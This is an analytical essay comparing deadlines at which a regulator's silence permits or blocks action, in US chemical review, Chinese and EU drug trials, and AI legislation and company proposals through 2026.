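Officials can also refuse an application to avoid missing the deadline. Clarington said that Ontario's rule could force a municipality either to refund the fee or to deny an application that only needed more time. The complaint is plausible, but Clarington stood to lose money and gave no count of refusals. California's Act expressly allows a city to reject a project because the developer supplied inadequate information. The San Francisco data cover only approved projects, so they can't show how often the city rejected projects for this reason.

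Opponents can also delay a project after the clock has stopped. San Francisco found in August 2022 that 2550 Irving Street, a plan for 90 affordable homes, qualified for fast approval under SB 35. A neighbourhood association worried about toxic contamination then appealed against the demolition permit, which suspended work until the city's Board of Appeals rejected the appeal 3–2 in February 2023. The association then appealed against the construction permit and lost on a tied vote in August. Before both hearings, the state housing department told the board in writing that it should not hear such appeals.

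## Reviews that changed what silence means, 2016 to 2026

The best test of a default-to-proceed deadline comes when the law changes what a reviewer's silence means but the reviewer's work stays the same. Two changes come closer to this than the 1962 change to US drug sales law, which also introduced a new standard of proof. In 2016 the United States stopped treating silence as permission to make a new chemical, and in 2018 China began treating it as permission to run a drug trial. The European Union also rewrote its rule on silence for drug trials, effective from 2022, but a regulator's silence already had some legal effect there.

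### New chemicals before and after June 2016

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), a company that wants to make or import a new chemical must first send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice. Until 2016, the company could start ninety days later unless the EPA found an unreasonable risk and acted against it, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The EPA made a formal finding on about 20% of notices and "dropped" the other 80% from review, letting those chemicals go to market, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

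An amendment that President Obama signed in June 2016 reversed the default. The EPA must now make a finding on every notice, and the company has to wait for it. If the agency finds that a chemical is not likely to pose an unreasonable risk, the company may proceed without restrictions. If the agency finds that the chemical may pose such a risk, or that it has too little information to judge, it must issue an order, which usually limits how the company may make or use the chemical and sometimes requires tests before production. The EPA can also ban a chemical.

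GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) describes the review's thirteen steps. Staff first check that the notice is complete, and the ninety days begin only when they decide it is. Specialists then work out the chemistry, where the substance would end up in the environment, how toxic it is to people and wildlife, and how much of it workers would be exposed to. If the result is an order, the company has to sign it. In April 2025, 81 notices were waiting for a company's signature.

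### What happened to the ninety days

The amendment kept the ninety-day limit, but as a goal for review time. The EPA completed 1,163 reviews of premanufacture notices between 2017 and May 2022, and about 8% of them took ninety days or less, by a rough calculation from GAO's yearly figures. In each of those years, more than half took over 180 days. Of the notices that arrived in 2018, 10% were still under review in May 2022.

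GAO's figures also allow a comparison with a separate kind of notice, which companies file under the same law to sell a genetically engineered microbe, such as one used to make an enzyme. These notices have the same ninety-day limit and also need an affirmative finding.

| Year of completion | Premanufacture notices reviewed within 90 days | Microbial notices reviewed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
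| 2017 | 7% | 93% |
| 2018 | 3% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8% | 92% |
| 2021 | 6% | 97% |

Affirmative approval therefore doesn't have to be slow, even at the EPA. There were only 13 to 40 microbial notices a year, and the agency cleared all but one without restrictions, so they were probably easier to review. They also go through a different process from the thirteen steps. But if fear of signing were the main cause of delay, it should have slowed these reviews too.

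The EPA disputes that it missed its deadlines. Its regulations let a company voluntarily suspend the review period, and officials told GAO that they had obtained suspensions in almost all of the late cases. The agency checked its records and found only 22 reviews that had passed the deadline without a suspension, which it attributed to data entry errors.

These suspensions are clock stops, and the new default makes them hard to refuse. Before 2016, a company that declined to suspend could start work on day 90 unless the EPA acted. Now it gains very little by declining, because it can't start without a finding, and the EPA, if pressed for an answer, might decide it has too little information. The EPA must refund the fee if it misses the deadline. But the refund, like Ontario's, doesn't give the applicant permission, and it can't fall due while the clock is stopped.

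The EPA can also formally extend a review by up to ninety days for good cause, but it must publish its reasons, and the company can challenge them in court. Between 2016 and GAO's report, the EPA did this once, because of a government shutdown.

### Where the backlog came from

The EPA's yearly figures show how the backlog has changed. The table counts premanufacture notices, microbial notices and notices of significant new uses of a chemical. The number waiting is calculated from the notices received and completed since June 2016. Completed notices include those that companies withdrew, but the last column excludes withdrawals.

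| Fiscal year | Received | Completed | Waiting at year end | Share of decisions that restricted or blocked the chemical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 423 | 78% |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 574 | 78% |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 374 | 23% |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 249 | 34% |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 302 | 42% |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 384 | 71% |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 439 | 81% |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 415 | 78% |

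The EPA had two backlogs. The first built up just after the amendment, when the agency had to make findings on hundreds of notices that it would once have dropped. Officials compared the work to building an airplane while flying it. By the end of fiscal year 2020 the agency had cleared more than half of that backlog under the new default. The queue then grew again because completed reviews fell by more than half, while filings stayed near 200 a year.

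The law was the same in 2019 as in 2022, so the new default can't explain the second backlog. Staffing explains some of it. In October 2020 a reorganization moved about 15% of the staff who reviewed new chemicals to work on existing ones. By June 2022 the division had two human health assessors, whose work is critical to these reviews. The EPA's whole chemicals office had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff that year and estimated it needed 374. Its budget requests had been roughly level since 2016.

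Policy probably mattered as well. Under the same statute, the EPA restricted or blocked 23% of the chemicals it decided on in fiscal year 2019 and restricted 81% in 2023. The mix of chemicals may have changed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain that increase. An order restricting a chemical takes longer than a clearance because staff have to write it and agree on the terms with the company.

Companies cause some of the delay. When a company sends missing data late, assessors often have to redo their work. The EPA told GAO that this can happen several times in one review and add months. In the six months to March 2025, staff completed 178 first risk assessments, including those for small-volume exemptions, and 80 reassessments.

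The EPA says the amendment increased its workload about fivefold, because it went from making findings on 20% of notices to all of them. The number of findings rose by less than that because companies filed fewer notices. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* reports 628 notices of these three kinds in fiscal year 2015, and 20% of that is about 125 findings. The 450 notices of 2017 required about three and a half times as many findings, and the 192 notices of 2024 about one and a half times as many. Each finding may take more work than it used to, but the number of findings cannot account for a queue of more than 400 in 2024.

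The fall in filings may be a drawback of the change. In *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade group, blames uncertainty about review times. New fees may be another cause. The sharpest fall in the EPA's figures, from 413 notices to 202, came in fiscal year 2019, and the agency finalized a new fee schedule in October 2018, the first month of that fiscal year.

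GAO and the EPA disagree about how to fix the delays. The EPA says it mainly lacks money and staff. GAO agreed that the division was short of staff. But it found in 2025 that the division did not follow most of 13 standard program management practices and had no systematic process for following them. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, reported this as GAO siding with the manufacturers. Of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed, 16 had experienced delays, and the manufacturers also mentioned inadequate staffing. Six said delays gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones.

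The new default changed what happened when EPA reviews ran late, not how fast the staff worked. Under the old rule, an agency with two health assessors would have dropped more notices from review, and the chemicals would have gone on sale. Under the new rule, the notices wait. The 777 notices that the EPA had cleared without restrictions by April 2025 give a rough idea of the effect. Under the old law, the companies that filed them could generally have started on day 90, so most of their wait beyond that date is due to the new default. Another 1,024 decisions restricted or blocked the chemical, and in many of those cases the wait was useful.

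### Restrictions and safety

The EPA now restricts or blocks a far larger share of new chemicals than it did before the law was amended in June 2016. From 1979 until then, it received 40,151 premanufacture notices and issued 1,729 consent orders, about 4%. Companies withdrew another 2,082 notices because the agency was about to act, and it wrote a rule on new uses of the chemical without issuing an order in 1,557 cases. Since the amendment, 57% of its decisions have restricted or blocked the chemical.

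The amended law requires an order whenever the EPA has too little information, so an order may reflect a gap in the data as much as a danger. The orders therefore don't show that the old default let through dangerous chemicals more than half the time. Outright refusals are still very rare. Between June 2016 and May 2022, the EPA banned no chemicals through these reviews and required testing before sale in 13 cases. In fiscal year 2024 it blocked ten chemicals, but a federal appeals court threw out nine of those orders.

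Nobody appears to have compared injuries or pollution from chemicals that entered the market because the EPA did not respond with those from chemicals it approved. This would be difficult because most of these chemicals have no register of users and some harms take decades to appear. Without such a comparison, the number of restrictions is some evidence that reviews under the old rule missed dangers, but, like the FDA's hold rate, it does not measure them.

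Delay may also do harm by keeping safer chemicals off the market. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, and the head of the EPA's chemicals office agreed at a Senate hearing that some companies design them to be safer. A representative of an environmental health group replied that speed is the wrong measure of the law, because its purpose is to ensure a thorough evaluation.

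Affirmative approval has also not ended disputes about whether reviewers are careful enough. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* reports an allegation by PEER, a whistleblower advocacy group, that EPA managers altered risk assessments to get chemicals to market. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two environmental groups went to a federal appeals court in August 2026 over the approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors. Opponents can challenge a formal approval in court, but they had no finding to challenge when the EPA simply dropped a notice.

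### Attempts to speed up chemical review in 2025 and 2026

On 28 May 2026 the American Chemistry Council counted 453 new chemicals under review. Of these, 416 had been waiting for more than ninety days and 307 for more than a year. The total includes cases in which the company needs to act next. In April 2025 the EPA counted 427 notices, and for 136 of them it was waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. The Council also acknowledged recent improvements, mainly for chemicals made in small quantities, which have a separate thirty-day review.

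The EPA's power to charge fees was due to expire in September 2026, which gave Congress a reason to reopen the law. A discussion draft from the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) would make several changes to the review of new chemicals:

- The EPA would have to assign staff within ten days of receiving a notice, and they would have to meet the company within thirty.
- A company could suspend the clock for no more than 180 days.
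- If the EPA missed the deadline, its Administrator would have to explain why in writing and could not delegate the task.
- To restrict a chemical as risky, the agency would have to find that harm is more likely than not.
- A company could seek an exemption for a chemical that another developed country had approved for the same use, and the EPA would presume that it was safe unless shown otherwise.

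The draft would not restore permission by silence, even though its other provisions favor applicants. The written explanation is a milder penalty than those cities have faced, and it is aimed at the Administrator's reputation. It might work for a few late cases, but an Administrator with 400 of them would probably sign the same standard paragraph for each. The limit on suspensions would matter more, although the company would still have to wait after the 180 days ran out.

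The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee took a different approach. Its *Summary of "The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act"* describes four tiers of review, so that staff would spend less time on familiar chemistry and more on novel substances. Companies could also get a faster review by paying an accredited outside assessor to certify a chemical before filing. This option resembles the FDA's 2026 pilot for drug trials and raises the same doubt about reviewers paid by applicants.

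SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that more than thirty scientists and health advocates urged senators not to weaken TSCA. Both sides wanted the EPA to have enough money. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) described broad agreement on renewing the fees and much less on anything else. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that a spending law signed on 2 September extended the fee authority. But in mid-November, Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026) was still advertising a talk on the "prospects" for legislation.

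### Drug trials in China since 2018

China changed its default in the opposite direction. Companies used to need the regulator's express approval to test a drug there. In July 2018 the agency now called the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) announced that a company could begin if it heard no objection within sixty working days, about twelve weeks. The change followed the American thirty-day rule for new trials but gave the regulator longer to object.

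*60 Day Window for Clinical Trial Approval Official, Says George Clinical*, in Pharma's Almanac, describes the steps before the sixty days begin. The company must first apply for a meeting with the NMPA's review centre. After the company files its application, the centre has five days to check that the papers are in order and either accept them or ask for corrections. The sixty days start only after this check, so they don't include time spent preparing for the meeting, waiting for it or acting on its advice.

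Estimates of the old waiting time vary widely. A consultant quoted in Fierce Biotech's *China's FDA to shift to U.S.-style clinical trial application process* put the average at 195 days. Regulatory Focus' *China's Evolving Regulatory Environment* (2020) gives one to two years for the period before 2015, and about three months under the new rule. Clarivate reports that by June 2019 the agency had cleared 744 applications under the new procedure in an average of 40 working days.

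That average implies that the agency cleared most of the trials by replying, rather than by letting the deadline pass. If it had never replied, every trial would have waited the full sixty days, so reviewers must have answered many applications well before then. The deadline may have prompted them to answer, but it's impossible to tell from the figures how many trials began because nobody had replied.

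Waits had also been falling before the default changed. Regulatory Focus (2018) found that, among imported drugs China approved in 2017, applications filed before December 2016 had taken an average of 18.5 months, while later ones took 8.6. The comparison understates the later group's wait, since an application filed in 2017 was counted only if it was approved by the end of that year. Even so, a large part of the improvement seems to have come while companies still needed the agency's express approval.

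The likely cause is a wider reform that began in 2015. The government set out to clear a backlog of applications, introduced priority review and hired many more reviewers. In 2018 it published guidelines for accepting data from foreign trials and drew up a list of urgently needed drugs already on sale abroad, according to Clarivate and Deloitte's *The rewards of regulatory change*. Because so many changes came within a few years, nobody can say how many days the new default saved.

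Trial numbers have the same problem. Applications to test the most innovative class of chemical drugs rose from 70 in 2015 to 143 in 2017, before silence meant permission, and stood at 132 by the end of November 2018. The growth that took China past the United States in phase 1 trials by 2021 therefore began under express approval. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) examined the 2015 reform using data from 2012 to 2021. Where approval times improved, applications and trials surged, but the drugs were little more innovative than before, judged by whether they had new biological targets. This is good evidence that faster review brings more research, but it concerns the whole reform, and the 2018 switch was only one part of that.

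By 2025 the average review took about fifty working days, according to NMPA's *Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing the Review and Approval* (2025). That is somewhat longer than the average reported in 2019, but the deadline has kept the typical wait far shorter than it used to be, even as Chinese drug research expanded. An agency that could let applications queue might not have kept waits this short.

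After a pilot that began in July 2024, the NMPA opened a faster channel in which it promises a review within thirty working days. The channel covers selected innovative drugs, such as those with state support, those on official lists for children or rare diseases, and those that companies are developing in several countries at once. The NMPA says it applies the same technical standards as before. It asks the doctors who will lead a trial to help assess the risks and review the plan before the company files, which moves some of the checking outside the agency.

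Companies that use the channel must promise that the first Chinese patient will sign a consent form within twelve weeks. The NMPA presents this commitment to a quick start as a fair return for the reviewers' time. It discourages companies from demanding an urgent review for a trial they are not ready to run, and other regulators with fast-track reviews could copy it with little effort.

The NMPA's explanation describes these safeguards but gives no figures on patients harmed in trials that began under either deadline. A study could compare serious injuries in early trials before and after July 2018, adjusting for the type of drug. Until someone publishes one, China's experience can support claims about speed and the volume of research, but not about safety.

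### Silence under the EU Clinical Trials Regulation

The European Union already allowed drug trials to proceed on a regulator's silence before its Clinical Trials Regulation, which was adopted in 2014 and has applied since 31 January 2022. Under the 2001 directive, a national regulator generally had sixty days to object. If it said nothing, the company could start the trial, provided an ethics committee had given a favorable opinion. Gene therapies and some other products needed written authorization.

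The Regulation splits the review of a trial planned for several countries into two parts. One of the countries, the reporting member state, leads a joint assessment of Part I, which covers the drug, the trial design and the risks to patients. Each country separately assesses Part II, which covers matters such as consent forms, recruitment, insurance and the suitability of hospitals. Each then has five days to send the company a single decision. If a country misses that deadline, the law treats the conclusion on Part I as its decision.

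A country that stays silent therefore adopts the finding of a reviewer who has read the file. This is much safer than a default under which silence may mean that nobody looked. If the reporting country finds the trial unacceptable, the trial is refused everywhere. If the reporting country is itself late, the others have no conclusion to adopt, so the company keeps waiting.

The Regulation also limits two of the tactics that weakened other deadlines. If the reporting country does not say in time that an application is incomplete, the law treats it as complete. Reviewers can stop to ask questions, but this can add only 31 days to the standard 45-day assessment, and the application lapses if the company doesn't answer in time. From filing to decision, a review takes at most 60 days without questions and 106 with them. The reporting country may take another 50 days to consult experts on certain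 advanced products.

Every trial still needs an ethical review, which each country organizes under its own law. A country must refuse a trial if an ethics committee has given a negative opinion that is binding for the whole country. Part II is the weak point because the deemed decision rests on Part I alone but counts as the country's decision on the whole application. On a literal reading, a country that found a serious fault in a consent form but failed to send its refusal in time would have authorized the trial. It could still suspend or revoke the authorization later, but by then patients might have begun to enroll.

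How much this matters depends on how often countries miss the five-day deadline. Without a count of tacit decisions and data on what happened to patients in those trials, nobody can tell whether the rule has sped up European research or caused harm. The count would need to separate countries that had finished their ethics review but failed to submit a decision from those that had not finished it.

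### The three changes compared

| | New chemicals, United States, 2016 | Drug trials, China, 2018 | Drug trials, European Union, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old default | Permission after 90 days of silence | No trial without express approval | Permission after 60 days of regulator's silence, but ethics approval required |
| New default | No production without a finding | Permission after 60 working days of silence | A silent country adopts the joint conclusion on Part I |
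| Change in time | From 90 days for most chemicals to more than 180 days for most completed reviews | From many months to about 40 to 50 working days, with much of the fall before the switch | Effect of the new default unknown |
| Evidence on safety | Many more restrictions, but no comparison of actual harm | None on injuries | None on trials authorized by silence |
| Other changes | Mandatory orders, short staffing, new fees, shifts in policy | Backlog clearance, hiring, priority review, foreign data | Joint assessment, a single application portal, fixed limits on questions |

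## Deadlines in AI laws and proposals, 2024 to 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, a regulator's silence can now authorize some tests of artificial intelligence, just as it can authorize some drug trials under other European rules. In the United States, three bills in Congress (S. 5616, the SANDBOX Act and the FRONTIER Act) contain other kinds of deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026, and they disagree about what should happen when an evaluator doesn't finish in time.

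| Text | What starts the clock | Length | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 60 | The company submits a test plan | 30 days | The test counts as approved, if national law allows tacit approval |
| S. 5616 (2024) | The reviewer accepts the developer's notice | 90 days | Not stated |
| SANDBOX Act (2025) | An agency receives a request to waive its rule | 90 days, or 120 with an extension | Presumed lack of objection |
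| FRONTIER Act (2026) | The government restricts a model | 45 days, then 90 at a time | The restriction lapses |
| OpenAI's plan (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's plan (2026) | No clock for the agency's review | None | The developer may release the model |

### Testing AI on the public in Europe

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on sale or into use, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If a company runs such a test on a system the Act classes as high-risk, which includes much software for hiring, policing and border control, it must follow the Act's *Article 60*.

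The company sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on the market) in the country where the test will take place. If the authority "has not provided an answer within 30 days", the law treats both the test and the plan as approved.

The FDA kept its sixty-day clock from running out on thalidomide by declaring the application incomplete. Article 60 has no such procedure, but it also doesn't define an "answer". An authority that wrote on day 29 to ask for more data could claim to have answered, and the company would then be waiting with no deadline for a decision. A court might decide that only a yes or a no counts. Until one does, a cautious company will probably treat any letter from the authority as a reason to wait.

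Deemed approval removes only the need for the authority's explicit approval. The company still has to register the test in an EU database and obtain informed consent from participants, who can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. A test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it first notifies the authority and explains why. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. It must also report any serious incident and either limit the harm immediately or suspend the test. It is liable for any damage, and any ethics review required by other laws still applies.

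The authority can inspect a test without warning. Under Article 76 of the EU AI Act, it can also suspend the test, end it or order changes. If it objects to a plan, it must give its grounds and explain how the company can challenge the objection. The FDA has a similar arrangement for drug trials, and the argument for treating silence as permission is much the same. The test is temporary, the authority knows about it, and officials can still step in if they missed a fault in the first thirty days.

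That case is weakest for police systems. If asking for consent would make a law-enforcement test impossible, the company may proceed without it, as long as the test does not harm the subjects and the company deletes their data afterwards. Yet even this kind of test can count as approved after thirty days without a reply. The FDA, by contrast, does not treat silence as approval for emergency research on patients who cannot consent.

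Countries do not have to accept the thirty-day default. Where national law does not provide for tacit approval, a test cannot start until it is authorized, so the same plan could go ahead on day 31 in one country and still be waiting in another. A ministry draft of Germany's implementing law included the thirty-day rule, which the country's AI industry association, the KI-Bundesverband (2026), welcomed as a strong signal against delay. It is less certain whether the final law, which Germany published in July, kept the rule. If some countries keep it and others don't, researchers will eventually be able to compare the two defaults for the same kind of test in the same years, which was never possible with drug and chemical review.

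### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept Article 60's thirty-day deadline and its rule on what silence means, but extended the article to high-risk AI in medical devices and several other kinds of product that have their own EU safety laws. The article had previously covered only the sensitive uses listed in one of the Act's annexes.

Legislators wrote a new Article 60a for a further group of products, including aircraft and industrial machinery. Each country may choose whether to allow real-world tests of these products. If it does, the company and the authority must agree on the testing plan. Silence does not count as agreement, so these tests need affirmative approval. Article 60a also omits the requirement that the company be able to reverse the system's decisions, presumably because nobody can undo what a machine has already done. As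 a result, a test can begin by default only if somebody can reverse the system's decisions, which is sensible whether or not legislators planned it.

Companies that test inside a "regulatory sandbox", a program in which officials supervise the development of a new system, must also agree on a plan with those officials. The thirty-day rule is therefore for companies that want to test without that supervision. Every EU country must have access to at least one sandbox by August 2027.

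Article 60 has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed most duties for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk, to December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not postpone Article 60. As a result, a company testing hiring software today might argue that it needs no approval because no system is legally high-risk yet.

It is unclear whether any company has used the thirty-day rule, and four months would be too short to judge it. The European Commission should be able to count the tests from the EU database. But Article 60 doesn't require authorities to record whether they read and approved a plan or never read it, and without that record the count would be of very little use for judging the default's effect.

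### S. 5616 and the ninety-first day

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), a U.S. Senate bill, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review AI models before release. Senator Mitt Romney introduced it with four colleagues from both parties. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

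A developer would have tested its model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, using an evaluation that the office designed, and submitted the results with a written notice. The Under Secretary in charge could then open a review and had to finish it within ninety days. If the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, the Under Secretary could prohibit the release, with an explanation. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

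The sponsors did not say what would happen on day 91, or that the developer had to wait until day 90. The only ban on release applied to models that the Under Secretary had already prohibited. On a literal reading, a developer that had run the evaluation and sent its notice could release the model the next day. The sponsors are unlikely to have wanted that, since they called the procedure a "pre-deployment review". Officials might have closed the gap by regulation, because the bill let the Commerce Secretary set timelines for the developer's duties.

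If the office had finished its review on day 120 and found the model dangerous, the developer could have argued that the power to prohibit it had expired. The developer would probably have lost, because American courts rarely treat a missed deadline as ending an agency's power unless the statute says so. The ninety days would then have been a goal for review time. The developer could have released the model at any point before a prohibition, and the office could still have prohibited it after the deadline, but by then strangers might have copied the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

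The office would also have controlled when its ninety-day deadline started, because the period ran from its "acceptance" of the notice and the bill set no standard for acceptance. A developer whose model the office had prohibited could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary, each with its own ninety-day deadline. If either decision came late, the prohibition would have stayed in place, as a clinical hold does.

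The bill would also have required developers to follow federal standards for cybersecurity and for testing models during training. But the review would have covered only releases outside the developer's custody, so a company could have trained a model and used it internally without review. The sponsors introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

### Waivers under the SANDBOX Act

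Senator Ted Cruz's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would use a deadline to lift existing rules. A company could apply to the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a two-year waiver from a federal regulation that stood in the way of an AI product. The Director would have fourteen days to send the completed application to every agency whose rules the waiver would affect.

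Each agency would then have 90 days to approve or deny the request, and could ask for one 30-day extension. If an agency sent no decision by its deadline, the Director would have to presume that the agency did not object, and could then proceed. The deadline would fall no later than 104 days after the company completed its application, or 134 days with the extension.

Refusing a waiver would take an agency much more work than not responding. The agency would have to explain how the waiver could harm people's health, damage their property or expose them to unfair trade practices, how likely that was, and why a partial or modified waiver would not solve the problem. The Director could still overrule the refusal on appeal. An overworked official who set a request aside under this bill would help waive the agency's own rule, whereas an overworked IRB member who does the same holds up the research.

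Even if the agency never responds, a waiver takes effect only when the company signs an agreement with the Director and the head of the agency. The agreement's terms are meant to reduce the risks that the agency listed in its decision, but an agency that made no decision has listed no risks for them to address. The bill also leaves unclear whether an agency head who ignored the application could block the waiver by not signing the agreement. The company could go to court if the Director failed to supply an agreement, but the bill names no such remedy against an agency head who won't sign.

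The Director could also file applications, in which case an agency's silence could advance the White House's own request. A company could ask for four renewals of a waiver, for a total of up to ten years. The Director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the agreement.

If the FDA doesn't respond in time, a drug trial begins but must still follow all the usual rules. Under the SANDBOX Act, which had not become law by February 2026, an agency's silence would remove a rule, possibly one that Congress had ordered the agency to write. The agency would have put most such rules through public comment before adopting them, so removing one is a large consequence for a missed deadline.

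### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) puts the deadline on the government's power to stop work. Nobody would need permission to build or release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Unlike a prohibition under S. 5616, an order could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release.

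These orders are restrictions that expire. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the danger. Before that, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The table shows the longest timetable if the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day and the Secretary issues a final order the day before the provisional one expires.

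| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 44 | The Secretary issues a final order |
| 45 | Without a final order, the provisional order would lapse |
| 134 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 224 | The first renewal lapses unless the Secretary renews it again |

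A developer could shorten a provisional order by asking for a hearing sooner, because the order also lapses seven days after the hearing decision. If the developer applied on day 1 and the Secretary took the full thirty days, the order would end on day 38.

If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order until after deciding the case. If that decision comes late, the provisional order expires on day 45 and the developer can resume work. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. The 1938 drug law put no such limit on restarting its clock.

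A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, and each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so an official could in principle renew an order every ninety days with nearly the same finding. This would be hard to do quietly, because the Secretary must publish each renewal and send it to Congress within three days, and the developer can challenge it in court. At the earlier hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order, and the developer doesn't have to prove the model safe. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* adds that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so none could use that ground to keep the model off the market after an order lapsed.

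The orders suit dangers that officials can already describe, but the bill gives the Secretary no way to hold a model merely because too little is known about it. Frances Kelsey held thalidomide back for 542 days, which would have required a final order and five renewals under this timetable. But she could not have obtained the final order, because her doubts did not amount to a finding of imminent catastrophe.

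The proposal relies on private reviewers to inform the Secretary. The largest developers would have to retain a licensed independent verification organization to assess their safeguards continuously. The organization would alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Even with that help, 45 days is a short time to understand an unfamiliar system, hold a hearing and write a finding that will withstand a court challenge.

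### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier AI models. OpenAI wants Congress to require a CAISI evaluation before public release, but only for the most capable models, and only after CAISI has built up enough expertise and capacity. Companies already work with CAISI voluntarily. An executive order in June was also voluntary, allowing developers to give the government access to some models for up to thirty days before a wider release, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*.

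CAISI would test a model's capabilities and how well its safeguards work, and would recommend changes, but it could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Congress would also set thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, so that a company could make small updates without waiting for one each time.

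OpenAI asks for a "defined statutory timeline" but doesn't say how many days it should last or when it would start. If CAISI failed to finish its review in time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. This default-to-proceed deadline is unusual because CAISI could not stop the release even if it finished on time and objected.

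Most of the constraints OpenAI lists apply to the government. The plan doesn't address developers that give CAISI access late or hand over a different version from the one they intend to sell. Congress would have to start the review period when CAISI has working access to the final model, or companies could use up the review time themselves. It would also have to prevent CAISI from endlessly declaring the access inadequate, which is how many permit offices have avoided their deadlines.

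OpenAI also does not say what would happen to an unfinished evaluation. CAISI could complete it after the release, and the results would still be useful if the company could tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Another OpenAI recommendation would give companies a reason to cooperate by requiring federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. A company that released a model because CAISI ran out of time might then have no government customers for it until CAISI or another recognized evaluator had finished.

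The deadline would not affect research inside a company, because the evaluation is required only before public release. For internal work, OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by outside organizations certified by CAISI. These would cover how a company uses powerful models internally and its progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. The assessments would inform the government but would not delay anything.

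### The overload objection

Two weeks later the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a provision-by-provision commentary under the same title. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected that the deadline would relax the rules when CAISI was overloaded, with more models released unexamined as its workload grew. Khan called this "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission" and considered it the plan's central weakness.

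Overload is a realistic worry. An earlier House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expected computing power to be the lesser problem, since testing a model takes much less of it than training does. It would be harder to hire experts whom AI companies can pay much more, and to set up computers cleared for classified work. Companies also choose when to submit their models, so a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could wait until several rivals had submitted theirs.

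Khan proposed either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or changing what happens at the deadline, for example by granting a time-limited extension. An extension would help with a temporary surge in models. Suppose, for illustration, that CAISI can evaluate three models a month and each has a one-month deadline. Two models usually arrive each month, but one month six arrive. Without an extension, three of the six are released unevaluated. With a single one-month extension, CAISI clears the backlog over the following months and evaluates every model within two months of its arrival.

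Now suppose that four models arrive every month and CAISI can still evaluate only three. Without an extension, one in four is released unevaluated. With an extension, CAISI can keep up for four months by carrying the excess into the next month. From the fifth month, one model in four is again released unevaluated, and every developer waits two months instead of one. An extension can help with a temporary rush, but if CAISI is permanently short of staff, the extension soon adds delay without adding evaluations.

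The best reply to Khan is that a compulsory evaluation with no deadline would let CAISI, or a political appointee with a grudge against the company, keep a model off the market without finding anything wrong with it, by leaving the evaluation unfinished. A staff shortage can have the same effect without any ill will, as it did in the EPA's chemical reviews. Khan accepted part of this argument, agreeing that OpenAI's design avoids putting "a single government censor" between a company and its release and calling that a legitimate aim. OpenAI could add that its plan would not begin until CAISI had the capacity to do the work.

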